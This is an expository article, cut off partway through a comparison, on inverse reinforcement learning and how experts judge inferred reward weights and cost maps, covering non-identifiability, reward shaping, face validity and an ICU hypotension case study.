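# Expert review of learned reward weights and cost maps

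## Inferred rewards, cost maps and the judgement asked of an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from recorded behaviour, on the assumption that the behaviour roughly maximises it. A reward function assigns each situation a number, which is higher for situations more worth reaching. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace IRL to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and show that economists had independently developed much the same mathematics.

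The approach is appealing when people can do a task well but cannot write down what they are aiming at. However, somebody has to decide whether to believe the learned reward, and usually there is no true reward to compare it with. Researchers therefore show it to a clinician, a roboticist or another expert and ask whether it looks sensible. That expert is the reviewer, and the person whose behaviour the program learned from is the demonstrator. They may be the same person.

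### From behaviour to weights

IRL describes behaviour with four terms: state, action, policy and reward. For a patient on a mechanical ventilator, the state is the patient's condition at a given moment, and the action is what the clinician does next. The policy is the rule, often probabilistic, that maps states to actions. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) modelled these decisions in intensive care in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*. Their model has eight actions, because the clinician either keeps the ventilator running or withdraws it, and in both cases picks one of four levels of sedative. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that the reward in this model falls when vital signs leave their normal range or change suddenly, and with every extra hour on the ventilator. It rises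 when the patient is taken off the ventilator successfully and falls when an attempt fails.

Driving is a simpler case. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses demonstrations from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whose GPS traces covered twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The state is the road segment the driver is on, one of over 300,000, and the action is the choice of road at the next junction. The policy is how the driver makes those choices. Reward is easier to discuss here as its negative, cost, which includes time, fuel, stress and anything else drivers want less of.

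A reward could in principle depend on anything. In practice the designers pick a list of features, measured quantities such as blood pressure or miles of interstate, and most often they make the reward a weighted sum of them:

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and w is the list of reward weights. Each weight is the amount that one unit of its feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. The taxi model's 22 features are the miles driven on each category of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the number of turns of each kind. A route's reward is the sum of its segments' rewards, so it depends only on the route's feature totals.

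Those totals are also what the program uses to find w. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, put the idea concretely. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, a model of that driver should, on average and over the same trips, do so too. Matching the totals is not enough by itself. A model could avoid interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that one drive in circles until the numbers came right. Maximum-entropy IRL excludes such contrivances. Among all the probability distributions over routes that match the totals, it selects the one that spreads probability most evenly. That distribution has a known form, and w is the set of weights that makes it satisfy

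Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃, with P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z

where ζ is a route, f(ζ) its feature totals, f̃ the average totals in the demonstrations, and Z the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

A simple example shows how a weight is calculated. Suppose two routes lead to the same place and differ only in that one crosses a bridge. If drivers take the bridge on a quarter of their trips, the model's expected number of crossings per trip must be 0.25, so exp(w)/(1 + exp(w)) = 0.25 and the bridge's weight w is about −1.1. With many features, the program starts from guessed weights and adjusts them until the model's expected counts match the demonstrators'. It raises the bridge weight if the demonstrators cross more bridges than the model predicts, and lowers it if they cross fewer.

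The 2008 method has a flaw when outcomes are random, as with patients' responses to treatment. Rawat and Rust note that it then biases the result towards risk-seeking, and that a 2010 revision by Ziebart's group corrects this by measuring only the randomness of the choices. Neither version guarantees that the weights are the demonstrator's own, because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well. This non-identifiability is why the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the whole problem "inherently ill-posed".

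### What the reviewer looks at

The simplest thing to show a reviewer is the list of weights. Ziebart and colleagues converted theirs into seconds and fixed interstate driving at 65 miles an hour, so a mile of interstate takes about 55 seconds and every other type of road and turn has a value on the same scale. They also learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which counts against routes made up of many short streets. A taxi driver can have an opinion on how many seconds a hard left turn should add without knowing any mathematics. The ventilator model reduces to seven constants, and a clinician could look at how it weighs an extra hour on the machine against a failed attempt to come off it.

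A single weight is too crude for some quantities, such as blood pressure, which can be dangerously high or dangerously low, because it makes every additional unit count for the same amount in the same direction. Some models therefore replace the weight with a shape function, a curve that gives the feature's contribution at each of its values. The reviewer then gets one curve per feature and can check, for instance, that the curve for blood pressure is flat across the healthy range and drops on both sides.

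For robots that cross open ground, the reviewer usually sees a cost map, a grid laid over the terrain in which each cell holds the cost of crossing it. Colours distinguish low-cost from high-cost ground. The map does not show the weights themselves, so the reviewer judges their combined effect in particular places, such as whether a ditch has a higher cost than the track beside it.

The size of a model limits how an expert can review it. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 model of route preferences in Google Maps, with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips. Nobody can read through that many parameters, so a reviewer could look only at maps or at samples of the model's routes.

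### Face validity

A reward that looks right to the person inspecting it has face validity. The term comes from psychological testing, where Charles Mosier criticized it in 1947. *Challenging the notion of face validity* (Newfields, 2002) repeats his warning that the concept is "glib and comforting to those whose lack of time, resources, or competence" keeps them from establishing validity in any other way. *Face Validity Revisited* (Nevo, 1985) is more favourable, proposing a definition with four facets and presenting data suggesting that face validity can be measured reliably. Reliable measurement is a modest gain, because people may agree about how a test looks and all be wrong about how it works.

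Other kinds of validity require more than inspection. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe criterion-oriented validation, in which the investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the thing of interest for the same people, and computes a correlation. For content validity, the investigator defines the whole domain of interest and shows that the test items are a fair sample of it. In IRL, the criterion would be the demonstrator's true reward, which is not available. The counterpart of content validity would be a check that the features cover whatever the demonstrators cared about, and a reviewer can approve a set of weights without considering whether they do.

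Where no criterion is good enough, Cronbach and Meehl recommend construct validation, the slow accumulation of indirect evidence from many sources. They do not require a measure to look valid. A column of mercury, they point out, has no face validity as an index of hotness, yet the thermometer largely replaced the human sense of temperature. Similarly, Binet's intelligence scale was first accepted because children's scores tended to agree with their schoolteachers' opinions of them, but by 1955 a psychologist would believe a high score even if three teachers complained about the child.

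Testing specialists still disagree about whether inspection deserves any weight. Popham (1990), in *Face Validity*, defines face validity as perceived legitimacy, a political matter with no necessary connection to sound inference. In one of his cases, an American state asked teachers who sought promotion to submit portfolios of lesson plans and exercises, which outsiders saw as an obviously fair test. Under pressure from the teachers' union, the state then published its detailed scoring criteria. Everyone built a portfolio to match, and the resulting top scores were useless for telling good teachers from poor ones, even though the portfolios looked as legitimate as before.

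Roberts (2000), in *Face validity*, defends face validity by defining it narrowly as a judgement made by simple inspection, which an expert can make as well as a layperson. An expert's quick look can cut a long list of instruments down to a few, raise caveats, and supply some evidence when a decision cannot wait. Newfields, in reply, considers face validity cosmetic, partly because the judges are mostly novices.

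That last complaint doesn't apply to the reviewers of inferred rewards, who are experts by design. Popham's objection still does, and Riachi and colleagues describe a case that illustrates it, though the reward in it was hand-written, not inferred. Researchers training a program to manage sepsis penalised high and rising values of the SOFA score, a clinical measure of organ failure. The learned policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients, even though the penalty seems reasonable. One explanation is that severe cases drew heavy penalties even when doctors treated them aggressively, and the records contained no untreated severe cases to show that doing nothing was worse. An expert reading only the reward could not have predicted this without knowing that the data lacked such cases.

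### Describing a goal and endorsing it

"Does this look sensible?" combines a descriptive question, whether the demonstrators were in fact pursuing this reward, with a normative one, whether anyone ought to pursue it. Ng and Russell had already considered both, since Rawat and Rust quote them as giving two motives for IRL: to model how humans and animals learn, and to build an agent that behaves successfully. A reward meant to model people has to pass the descriptive test, while one that will steer a machine has to pass the normative test, regardless of what the demonstrators were pursuing.

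Speeding shows the difference between the two. Ziebart and colleagues surveyed 21 college students who drove regularly in the city about how they felt in various driving situations. Eleven liked to exceed the speed limit, five disliked it and five did not care. The students stated these preferences; nobody inferred them from their driving. But if IRL, run on the trips of drivers like these, returned a positive weight on speeding, that weight would be correct as a description of the drivers but unacceptable as the goal of a navigation device.

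A reviewer who rejects that weight without giving a reason doesn't tell the developers what to fix. The program may have inferred the drivers' preferences incorrectly, in which case the developers need better data or different features. If it inferred them correctly, the reward should stand as a finding about the drivers, and the developers should change it before any machine acts on it. Judging whether an inferred reward is accurate also takes different knowledge from judging whether a machine should act on it. A senior clinician from another hospital may be able to judge what good care is without knowing what the recorded doctors were trying to do.

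In medicine, it is easy to slip from asking what reward clinicians follow to asking what reward a program should follow. Yu and colleagues want to infer the reward functions that clinicians "have in mind", but they want them so that a program can learn to make treatment decisions. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a 2020 review, objects that IRL assumes the recorded care is already optimal, which may not be true. Riachi and colleagues add that treating medical records as optimal defeats the purpose of improving on current practice. A doctor who orders many tests, they note, may simply be more averse to risk and readier to accept the expense, and a learned reward might reproduce this preference. Whether a hospital should adopt that preference is a separate decision. Riachi and colleagues still see IRL as a useful starting point for designing a reward.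 They reason that a safe new policy cannot stray far from what clinicians do now, so its reward should be close to theirs.

### Why ask an expert at all

Researchers can test an inferred reward without a reviewer, up to a point. Ziebart and colleagues held back 7,403 taxi trips and compared the predicted routes with the real ones. The maximum-entropy model's predictions shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' routes, against 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. But two other methods of learning the costs scored between 75% and 78%, so predictive accuracy does little to single out one set of weights. It also measures only how well a model describes what drivers do. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, the same researchers concede that the quality of a route recommendation is difficult to assess, and they measure prediction instead.

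The direct test of a reward would be to let a machine act on it and observe the results. Riachi and colleagues write that this is infeasible or even unethical with patients. *medR* (2026), a paper on designed clinical rewards, similarly notes that learning uses only old records, so nobody can explore to validate the reward signal.

A statistical substitute, off-policy evaluation, reweights existing records to estimate how a new policy would have performed, but its estimates can be badly wrong. Riachi and colleagues describe a study, again with a hand-written reward, of a program for ordering blood tests in hospital. According to the estimates, a policy that ordered tests at random, one time in a hundred, gained more information than the clinicians, who ordered tests more often.

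An afternoon with a clinician costs less than these options and puts no patient at risk, and the clinician can address the normative question, which measures of predictive accuracy cannot. These advantages do not make the clinician's judgement the missing criterion. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid" partly because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. They see no reason to prefer such a rating to the test it was supposed to check.

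## Preparing weights and cost maps for review

A clinician cannot judge a weight of −1.1 without knowing its unit, what counts as zero, and whether a weight of +2 would have fitted the same behaviour equally well. Developers can solve the first problem by labelling the units. The other two come from non-identifiability, and may lead even a careful reviewer to reject one reward and approve another although both produce exactly the same decisions. Before the review, developers therefore need to find out which differences between rewards their data can support.

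### How much the behaviour leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, examine how much of a reward can be recovered when the demonstrator takes better actions more often but not always, as in maximum-entropy IRL. In a model with 100 patient states and eight actions, a reward is a table of 800 numbers. Perfect knowledge of the policy supplies only 700 independent numbers, because the eight probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves 100 free numbers, one per state, which recording more patients cannot determine. Cao and colleagues prove that for any assignment of long-run values to the states, exactly one reward yields both those values and the observed policy.

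One reward in this family poses a problem for face validity. Rawat and Rust point out that a program can fit demonstrators' behaviour perfectly by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that they take it. This reward only restates what people usually do, but an expert might well approve it because it gives common actions higher rewards.

The ambiguity is worse if the model assumes that demonstrators always choose a best action. A constant reward makes every action a best one, so no single experiment can rule it out, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes.

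Restricting the reward to a few features removes much of this freedom. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify. It also proves that, without such a restriction, no number of demonstrators is enough to recover the reward if the state includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather. A bonus for sunny days, for example, favours no action over any other, so it doesn't affect anyone's choices.

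### Zero and scale

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best if every course of action lasts equally long. It can change the best policy in the many tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes this problem for rewards learned from people's preferences rather than from demonstrations. If each step before the goal has a reward of −1, the best policy is to reach the goal quickly. Adding 2 makes each step's reward +1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. In a ventilator model, a similar shift could turn the penalty for an extra hour on the machine into a reward.

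The baseline for rewards has to come from outside the data. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests treating a finished task as one that continues for ever in an end state with zero reward, so zero is the reward for being done. Economists more often give one reference action a known reward in every state. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, generalise this by fixing the average reward of a reference policy. Rawat and Rust warn that the choice is "far from innocuous", because a wrong reference value gives wrong rewards even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. If the developers have assumed that leaving treatment unchanged has zero reward in every state, they should tell the reviewer, because a clinician may object that this cannot hold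 for a patient in shock.

The scale of the rewards is also arbitrary, because multiplying them all by a positive number leaves the best policy the same. In maximum-entropy models, the size of the weights also reflects how consistently people choose, and van der Laan and colleagues note that the data cannot separate this consistency from the strength of people's preferences. If the drivers in the bridge example crossed on a tenth of their trips instead of a quarter, the weight would be about −2.2 instead of −1.1. They might dislike bridges twice as much, or dislike them the same amount but choose with half the randomness. Reviewers can therefore compare weights within one fit, where the scale cancels out, but not the sizes of weights from two different demonstrators.

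### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much larger family of harmless changes. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which is below 1 if later rewards count for less. The best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also show that, apart from positive rescaling and the addition of a constant, no other change is safe without further assumptions about the environment.

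A corridor that runs from A through B to C shows why this matters to a reviewer. Each step earns −1 and γ is 1. Now let the potentials of A, B and C be 0, 5 and 0:

- A to B: −1 + 5 − 0 = 4
- B to C: −1 + 0 − 5 = −6

The trip earns −2 under both rewards. A detour also earns the same total under both. Stepping back from B to A earns −6 under the second reward, and the route A, B, A, B, C totals −4 under either one, because the vehicle loses on leaving B whatever extra reward it gained by entering. Since only totals count in maximum-entropy IRL, no set of recorded trips from A to C can distinguish between the two rewards. Yet a roboticist looking at the second reward would see a strong attraction to B and a heavy penalty for reaching the destination, and would probably call it absurd.

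*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that the guarantee fails when training cuts episodes off at states with different potentials. If the corridor task stopped after one step, entering B would earn 4 and waiting at A would earn −1, although the original reward makes them equal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the potential as zero at terminal states.

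Skalse and colleagues describe another ambiguity, which arises when outcomes are random. Choices depend only on the average reward over the possible next states. If a treatment is equally likely to lead to recovery or a complication, rewards of +10 for recovery and −10 for the complication average to zero, and so do rewards of −10 for recovery and +10 for the complication. A reward table that rates complications above recovery could therefore fit the records as well as a sensible one, provided its entries can differ for each state and action.

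Many models avoid this by making the reward depend only on the state and action. The shaping term then becomes an average over likely next states, so the reward values depend on the original environment's transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust show that two such rewards, equivalent in the original environment, can produce different behaviour in a new one. A reviewer who approves a reward using one hospital's records therefore can't be sure it will suit a hospital whose patients respond differently.

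Shaping is less of a problem for cost maps if each cell has a single cost. In the corridor, arriving at B from A earns 4 but waiting in B still earns −1, so a map with one number for B cannot represent the shaped reward. Rolland and colleagues give a condition on the transition probabilities under which one demonstrator is enough to identify such action-independent rewards, up to a constant. Their result assumes that the true reward is action-independent, which would not hold for a slope with a low cost to descend and a high cost to climb.

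### Correlated features

Linear rewards with few features have a different weakness. When two features are nearly equal, different weights can give almost the same reward. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two readings of the same patient's blood pressure, with x₂ = x₁ + e and e small. The weights (1, 0) give a reward of x₁, and the weights (2, −1) give 2x₁ − x₂ = x₁ − e, so both predict nearly the same choices. A clinician would still object to the second pair because it rewards a higher x₁ but penalises a higher x₂.

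Both pairs belong to the family (1 + c, −c), which gives a reward of x₁ − ce, so the data determine c only through the small differences e. Suppose that, across the options open to the demonstrators, x₁ has a standard deviation of 1 and e varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. In a maximum-entropy model without random outcomes, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly 1/(σ√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the quantity it multiplies and n is the number of demonstrations. With 400 demonstrations, the standard error is 1/(20 × 1) = 0.05 for the sum of the two weights and 1/(20 × 0.05) = 1 for c. The sensible-looking pair and the odd-looking pair are therefore one standard error apart. Reducing the standard error of c to 0.05 would take 160,000 demonstrations.

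When several sets of weights fit the data equally well, the fitting routine often determines which set the reviewer sees. Here, a routine that penalises large squared weights would return about (0.5, 0.5). The clinician would see two reassuring positive numbers, even though the records support the other sets equally well.

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a method that trains a program on several given rewards rather than inferring them. The method corrects for correlations among the rewards before adding them up, and when two rewards become nearly identical, the smaller of their weights changes sign. With rewards for accuracy, format and output length, length received a weight of −0.15 because the other two already largely predicted it. The paper interprets the negative weight as a penalty on length beyond what accuracy and format predict,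 which does not by itself make the output shorter.

The same reading helps with inferred rewards. In the weights (2, −1), the −1 applies to comparisons between patients with the same x₁, so "Should a higher x₂ be worse?" is the wrong question to ask about it. A clinician may have no opinion about whether a slightly higher x₂ is better or worse among those patients. It is usually more useful to group such features and ask about their joint effect, which the data do determine.

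### From fitted numbers to a reviewable display

The first step is to settle the units. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a proof that the accuracy of IRL depends closely on how designers scale the features. Scaling also affects what a reviewer sees. A weight per mile is 1.6 times the same weight per kilometre, so ranking raw weights by size means little. The use of seconds in Ziebart and colleagues' taxi model is a good example to follow. If a reward loses 0.02 for each hour and each mmHg of blood pressure below target, and 0.5 for each extra hour on the ventilator, developers can tell a clinician that an hour at 25 mmHg below target carries the same penalty as an extra hour on the ventilator, and the clinician can dispute that comparison. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation is quicker, but the resulting weights depend on which patients happened to be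 in the records.

Developers should fix the scale and baseline before anyone looks at the result. A developer who tries several baselines and keeps the one that looks best has already done some of the selecting, so the reviewer's approval is less informative. For cost maps, fixing the scale means giving each cost the same colour on every map. If software fits the colour range to each map's own lowest and highest costs, a trivial difference between grass and gravel can look large.

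Each weight also needs a confidence interval. Van der Laan and colleagues observe that flexible IRL methods generally do not provide valid statistical inference, and that classical methods in economics provide it only if the assumed form of the reward is correct. Their method uses machine learning to estimate behaviour and transitions, and still gives confidence intervals that are valid in large samples for several quantities, including the coefficients of a normalised reward.

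Where no such formula is available, developers can refit the model. Refitting with different random seeds shows whether the optimiser reaches different solutions, and refitting without some demonstrators shows whether a few people have a large effect on the result. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (2023) trains an ensemble of networks instead of one and uses the variation in their predicted costs for each cell as a measure of uncertainty. A map of that variation, placed beside the cost map, would show the reviewer which costs are less reliable.

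Agreement among refits is weaker evidence that the data determine a weight than it seems, because the fitting routine itself can keep the weight fixed. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately stop their estimate from drifting in directions that the data cannot inform. This is sound practice, but it can make a weight come out the same in every refit. Reviewers should therefore receive the spread of refits together with a direct check of how strongly the data constrain each weight.

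Villin and colleagues base that check on curvature, which measures how much the demonstrator's best policy changes when the weights move in a given direction. If the curvature is zero, no number of demonstrations in that environment can narrow down the weights in that direction. If it is small, the region of plausible weights is long and thin, as it is for c above. Developers can grey out those weights or replace them with a combination that the data determine.

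The people preparing the weights can sometimes collect better data. Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments identify the reward up to a constant. Villin and colleagues chose the most informative environments and matched the results of other methods with as few as a fifth as many demonstrations. A robotics laboratory can vary the environment by changing an object's friction between demonstrations, but a hospital has no comparable control over how its patients respond to a sedative.

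The reviewer also needs to see which areas the data cover. Skalse and colleagues show that demonstrations give no information about the reward of transitions that nobody can reach, and that if demonstrators always act optimally, their demonstrations only loosely constrain the reward in reachable places they never visit. A cost map still colours cells in these places by extrapolating from their features. Developers can print the number of recorded passes over each region, or leave cells without data blank. The plots of learned robot-arm features in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) are white where there were no samples.

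Some methods fill gaps in the demonstrations with an assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proposes an optional penalty on rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal. The penalty may be a sensible precaution, but if a roboticist praises the resulting map for keeping the vehicle out of a swamp, that behavior may come from the penalty rather than the demonstrations.

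### What each form of reward shows and hides

The form of the reward determines how much of it a reviewer can inspect at all.

| Form | What the reviewer can read | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | The direction of each feature's effect and its rate of exchange with the others | Safe ranges and thresholds; trade-offs between correlated features |
| Bins or a tree | Explicit cut-offs and the reward on either side | Gradual change within a bin; how easily new data would move a cut-off |
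| Shape functions | The values at which a feature starts to matter, and how steeply | Effects that depend on two features together |
| Neural network | Its outputs on a map or along a recorded case | The reasons for those outputs; its behaviour in cases nobody plotted |

Researchers have fitted both linear rewards and additive rewards, which sum a curve for each feature (its shape function), to hospital data. Additive rewards need one more preparation step, which is to shift each curve so that it equals zero at a healthy value. Adding 3 to the whole blood-pressure curve and subtracting 3 from the heart-rate curve leaves every total unchanged, so the height of a single curve has no meaning on its own. Without the shift, a reviewer might wonder why normal blood pressure carries a three-point penalty. When features are correlated, bumps can also move from one feature's curve to another's, just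 as weight can shift between correlated features in a linear model.

Reward trees suit experts who already think in thresholds. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns a reward as a binary tree, with a test on the state and action at each fork and a reward at each leaf. A clinician can trace one patient's path through the tree and dispute a particular cut-off. However, the reward jumps at that cut-off, so two nearly identical patients on either side may receive very different rewards.

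### Making neural rewards readable

*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) takes advantage of non-identifiability by showing the reviewer the simplest of many equivalent rewards. Its method searches over potentials Φ for the shaped version that scores best on a measure of simplicity, without changing the network. One measure favours sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, and another favours smooth rewards, which change little from step to step.

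Jenner and Gleave tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 in one corner and zero elsewhere. After they disguised this reward with various potentials, including random ones, the search recovered something close to the original. The method worked less well on rewards learned from synthetic data. Rewards learned from comparisons between trajectories still looked very noisy after processing, and those learned by adversarial IRL, a neural method, were even further from the true reward. In mountain car, a standard control task, processing made the learned rewards much simpler but left some noise. Since the same processing removed pure shaping cleanly, they conclude that the remaining noise probably shows real errors in the learned reward. If so, a reviewer could concentrate on faults that no choice of potential explains. However, Jenner and Gleave judged readability from their own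 plots and did not test it on readers.

The simplest equivalent reward may not be the demonstrator's. In the corridor example, with the potentials of A and C kept at zero, the smoothness measure turns the forward-step rewards (4, −6) back into (−1, −1). The logarithmic version of the sparsity measure instead gives (0, −2) or (−2, 0), which puts the whole cost on one step. Both results are easy to read, but a reviewer who saw only the sparse one might ask why that step is so bad. Jenner and Gleave recommend showing several simplified versions, which would at least reveal that the location of the cost depends on how the reward is presented. They do not apply this search to scale, which their plots can accommodate. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related concern with its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures agreement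 between a reward and a person's rankings and is designed to be unaffected by shaping or positive rescaling.

Other methods choose among equivalent rewards during fitting. Adversarial IRL (2018) trains separate networks for the reward and the shaping term, so developers can discard the shaping term. According to Rawat and Rust, the separation is exact only if outcomes are not random and the reward depends on the state alone. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects the equivalent reward that is smallest in the least-squares sense. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* selects the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy assumed to be much worse. These rules make the result reproducible, but none of them is based on evidence about what the demonstrators wanted, so the rule used belongs in the reviewer's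 briefing along with the reward.

*GRACE* (2025) replaces the neural reward with Python code that large language models write from expert demonstrations, and presents the result as inherently interpretable and verifiable. Readers can trace in the code why a case scored as it did, but a clinician who does not program would need someone to translate it. Reviewers may also approve a function named "patient_is_stable" before anyone has checked what it computes. Developers could replace such names with neutral ones and show the conditions each function checks.

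## What clinicians concluded from inferred treatment goals

Few papers report what a clinician concluded from an inferred reward. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020) give the fullest account in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*. They studied how intensive care doctors treat hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure). They designed the reward so that an intensivist could read it, and had one intensivist do so.

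### A reward built for intensivists to read

Doctors treat hypotension mainly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Guidelines exist, but there is no consensus on how to apply them, and doctors may describe their own goals incompletely. An intensivist might explain that a vasopressor raises blood pressure but not mention keeping the dose low to avoid harm. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez hoped that an inferred reward would reveal such unstated goals.

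The study used data on 16,502 adult patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It divided each stay into half-hour steps and sorted the doses of each treatment into five levels, giving 25 possible actions per step. It set aside a fifth of the patients for testing.

Before choosing a form for the reward, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez interviewed intensivists, who tended to think of measurements as falling into categories, such as an acceptable or a concerning blood pressure. The reward therefore divides each feature into low, medium and high ranges, and gives every combination of ranges its own value between −1 and 1. The researchers fixed only the number of ranges, and the program learned the cut-offs.

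A table of combinations quickly becomes too large to read. The records contained 18 regularly updated measurements, and dividing each into three ranges would produce about 387 million combinations. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez consulted clinicians and kept five measurements: mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and lactate (which rises when tissues are short of oxygen). That left 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A penalty on large reward values then pushed most of the rewards towards zero, leaving only about 73 combinations with non-trivial rewards.

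The penalty shortens the table but makes the remaining 170 entries ambiguous. When a reward is near zero, a reviewer can't tell from the number alone whether it belongs to a patient in middling condition or to a combination too rare for the data to overcome the penalty.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez fitted the table with an adapted form of adversarial IRL, in which one part of the program proposes treatments and another learns to distinguish the resulting patient histories from the real ones. The reward rises for steps that resemble what clinicians did. This method normally requires trying out each proposed policy, which could not be done on patients. The program instead found similar patients who had received the proposed treatment and used what happened next to one of them. Because this works poorly for treatments that clinicians rarely gave, training started from a policy that already imitated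 the clinicians.

The researchers first tried the method on two standard problems whose true rewards they knew. In mountain car, it recovered a simple stepped reward close to the true one, while ordinary adversarial IRL produced a jagged curve. They could not do this check on the hospital data because the true rewards were unknown.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez measured action matching, the share of held-out steps at which the model's preferred action was the one the clinicians took. The model scored 64.43% with the readable reward and 71.08% with an unrestricted neural reward, while the imitation policy from which both versions started scored 73.69%. Many of the readable reward's misses were one dose level away, but the worst occurred at high doses. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suspect that doctors treating extreme cases use information beyond the five features.

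They had no way to show anyone the more accurate reward. A decision tree with 243 leaves, as many as the readable table has entries, approximated it with a typical error of 0.8 on a scale 2 units long. The intensivist therefore saw the less accurate reward, the only one he could read.

### What the intensivist accepted and questioned

A practising intensivist reviewed the learned cut-offs and a heat map of the rewards. The researchers wanted to know how the cut-offs compared with the values that lead clinicians to step up treatment.

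The upper range for blood pressure made sense to the clinician, and the cut-off for low urine output matched his own. The lower cut-off for blood pressure, around 47 mmHg, was lower than he expected, but he reasoned that a doctor might act at 55 to keep it from ever reaching 47. This is a good explanation, because a reward describes which conditions to avoid, and its cut-offs need not match the thresholds at which doctors start treatment to avoid them.

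However, the explanation would have fitted many other numbers. A cut-off of 55 would have matched the point at which he acts, and he could have accepted 50 for the same reason as 47. Where the ranges for the other three features differed from his own, he suggested that vasopressors and fluids mainly target blood pressure and urine output, so weaker signals for other features were reasonable. That may well be true, but he didn't count any of the differences against the reward, and nobody had asked him in advance which cut-offs he would reject.

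He was more definite about the direction of the rewards. Higher blood pressure and urine output earned more reward, and he confirmed that the treatments aim to raise both. The rewards for heart rate, lactate and creatinine also matched his idea of better health, although the treatments do not target these measurements directly. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez take this as a sign that clinicians may be protecting them implicitly. Clinicians may instead have been treating sick patients whose measurements improved together, and the review could not separate these explanations.

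The clinician objected to some rewards in the middle of the scale. In places the model penalised creatinine more than blood pressure, which he found counterintuitive. He pointed out that vasopressors and fluids have little effect on creatinine compared with blood pressure.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez reply that the reward only approximates what clinicians do, so they expect some inconsistencies. The intensivist's remark suggests a more specific cause. If neither treatment changes creatinine much, recorded choices contain little information about the size of a creatinine penalty, as with the bonus for sunny days.

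When the researchers ran the model several times, the combinations with rewards near +1 or −1 stayed much the same, but the order of the small and intermediate rewards changed. The rewards he questioned were in this less stable range, so he deserves credit for finding fault with the unreliable part of the table. But a different run might have ranked blood pressure above creatinine, leaving him no reason to object. His criticism may therefore apply to one fit of the model and not to the goals of the clinicians in the records. Comparing the runs would also have revealed the instability without his review.

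The researchers did not refit the model in response to the intensivist's comments, leaving such improvements to future work. They report that the review increased his confidence in choosing a reward for reinforcement learning, and they write that validation by experts "protects us from catastrophic outputs". One review cannot support that last claim, because it shows only that an intensivist could read the table and make a precise, technically useful criticism of it. He might not have noticed a dangerous reward, since as far as anyone knows he never saw one, and clinicians had helped choose the features from the start.

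### Similar accuracy, different goals

Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, compared a linear reward with an additive one, also for hypotension and using MIMIC-III. They divided 9,404 intensive-care stays into two-hour steps and assumed that doctors choose a treatment for the condition they expect it to produce. Both rewards therefore depend on predictions of 29 measurements at the next step.

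The linear and additive rewards predicted treatment about equally well. The linear reward matched 74.8% of the clinicians' actions and the additive one 74.7%, with reported margins of 0.4 and 0.3 points. Every method in the comparison scored between 72.0% and 74.8%.

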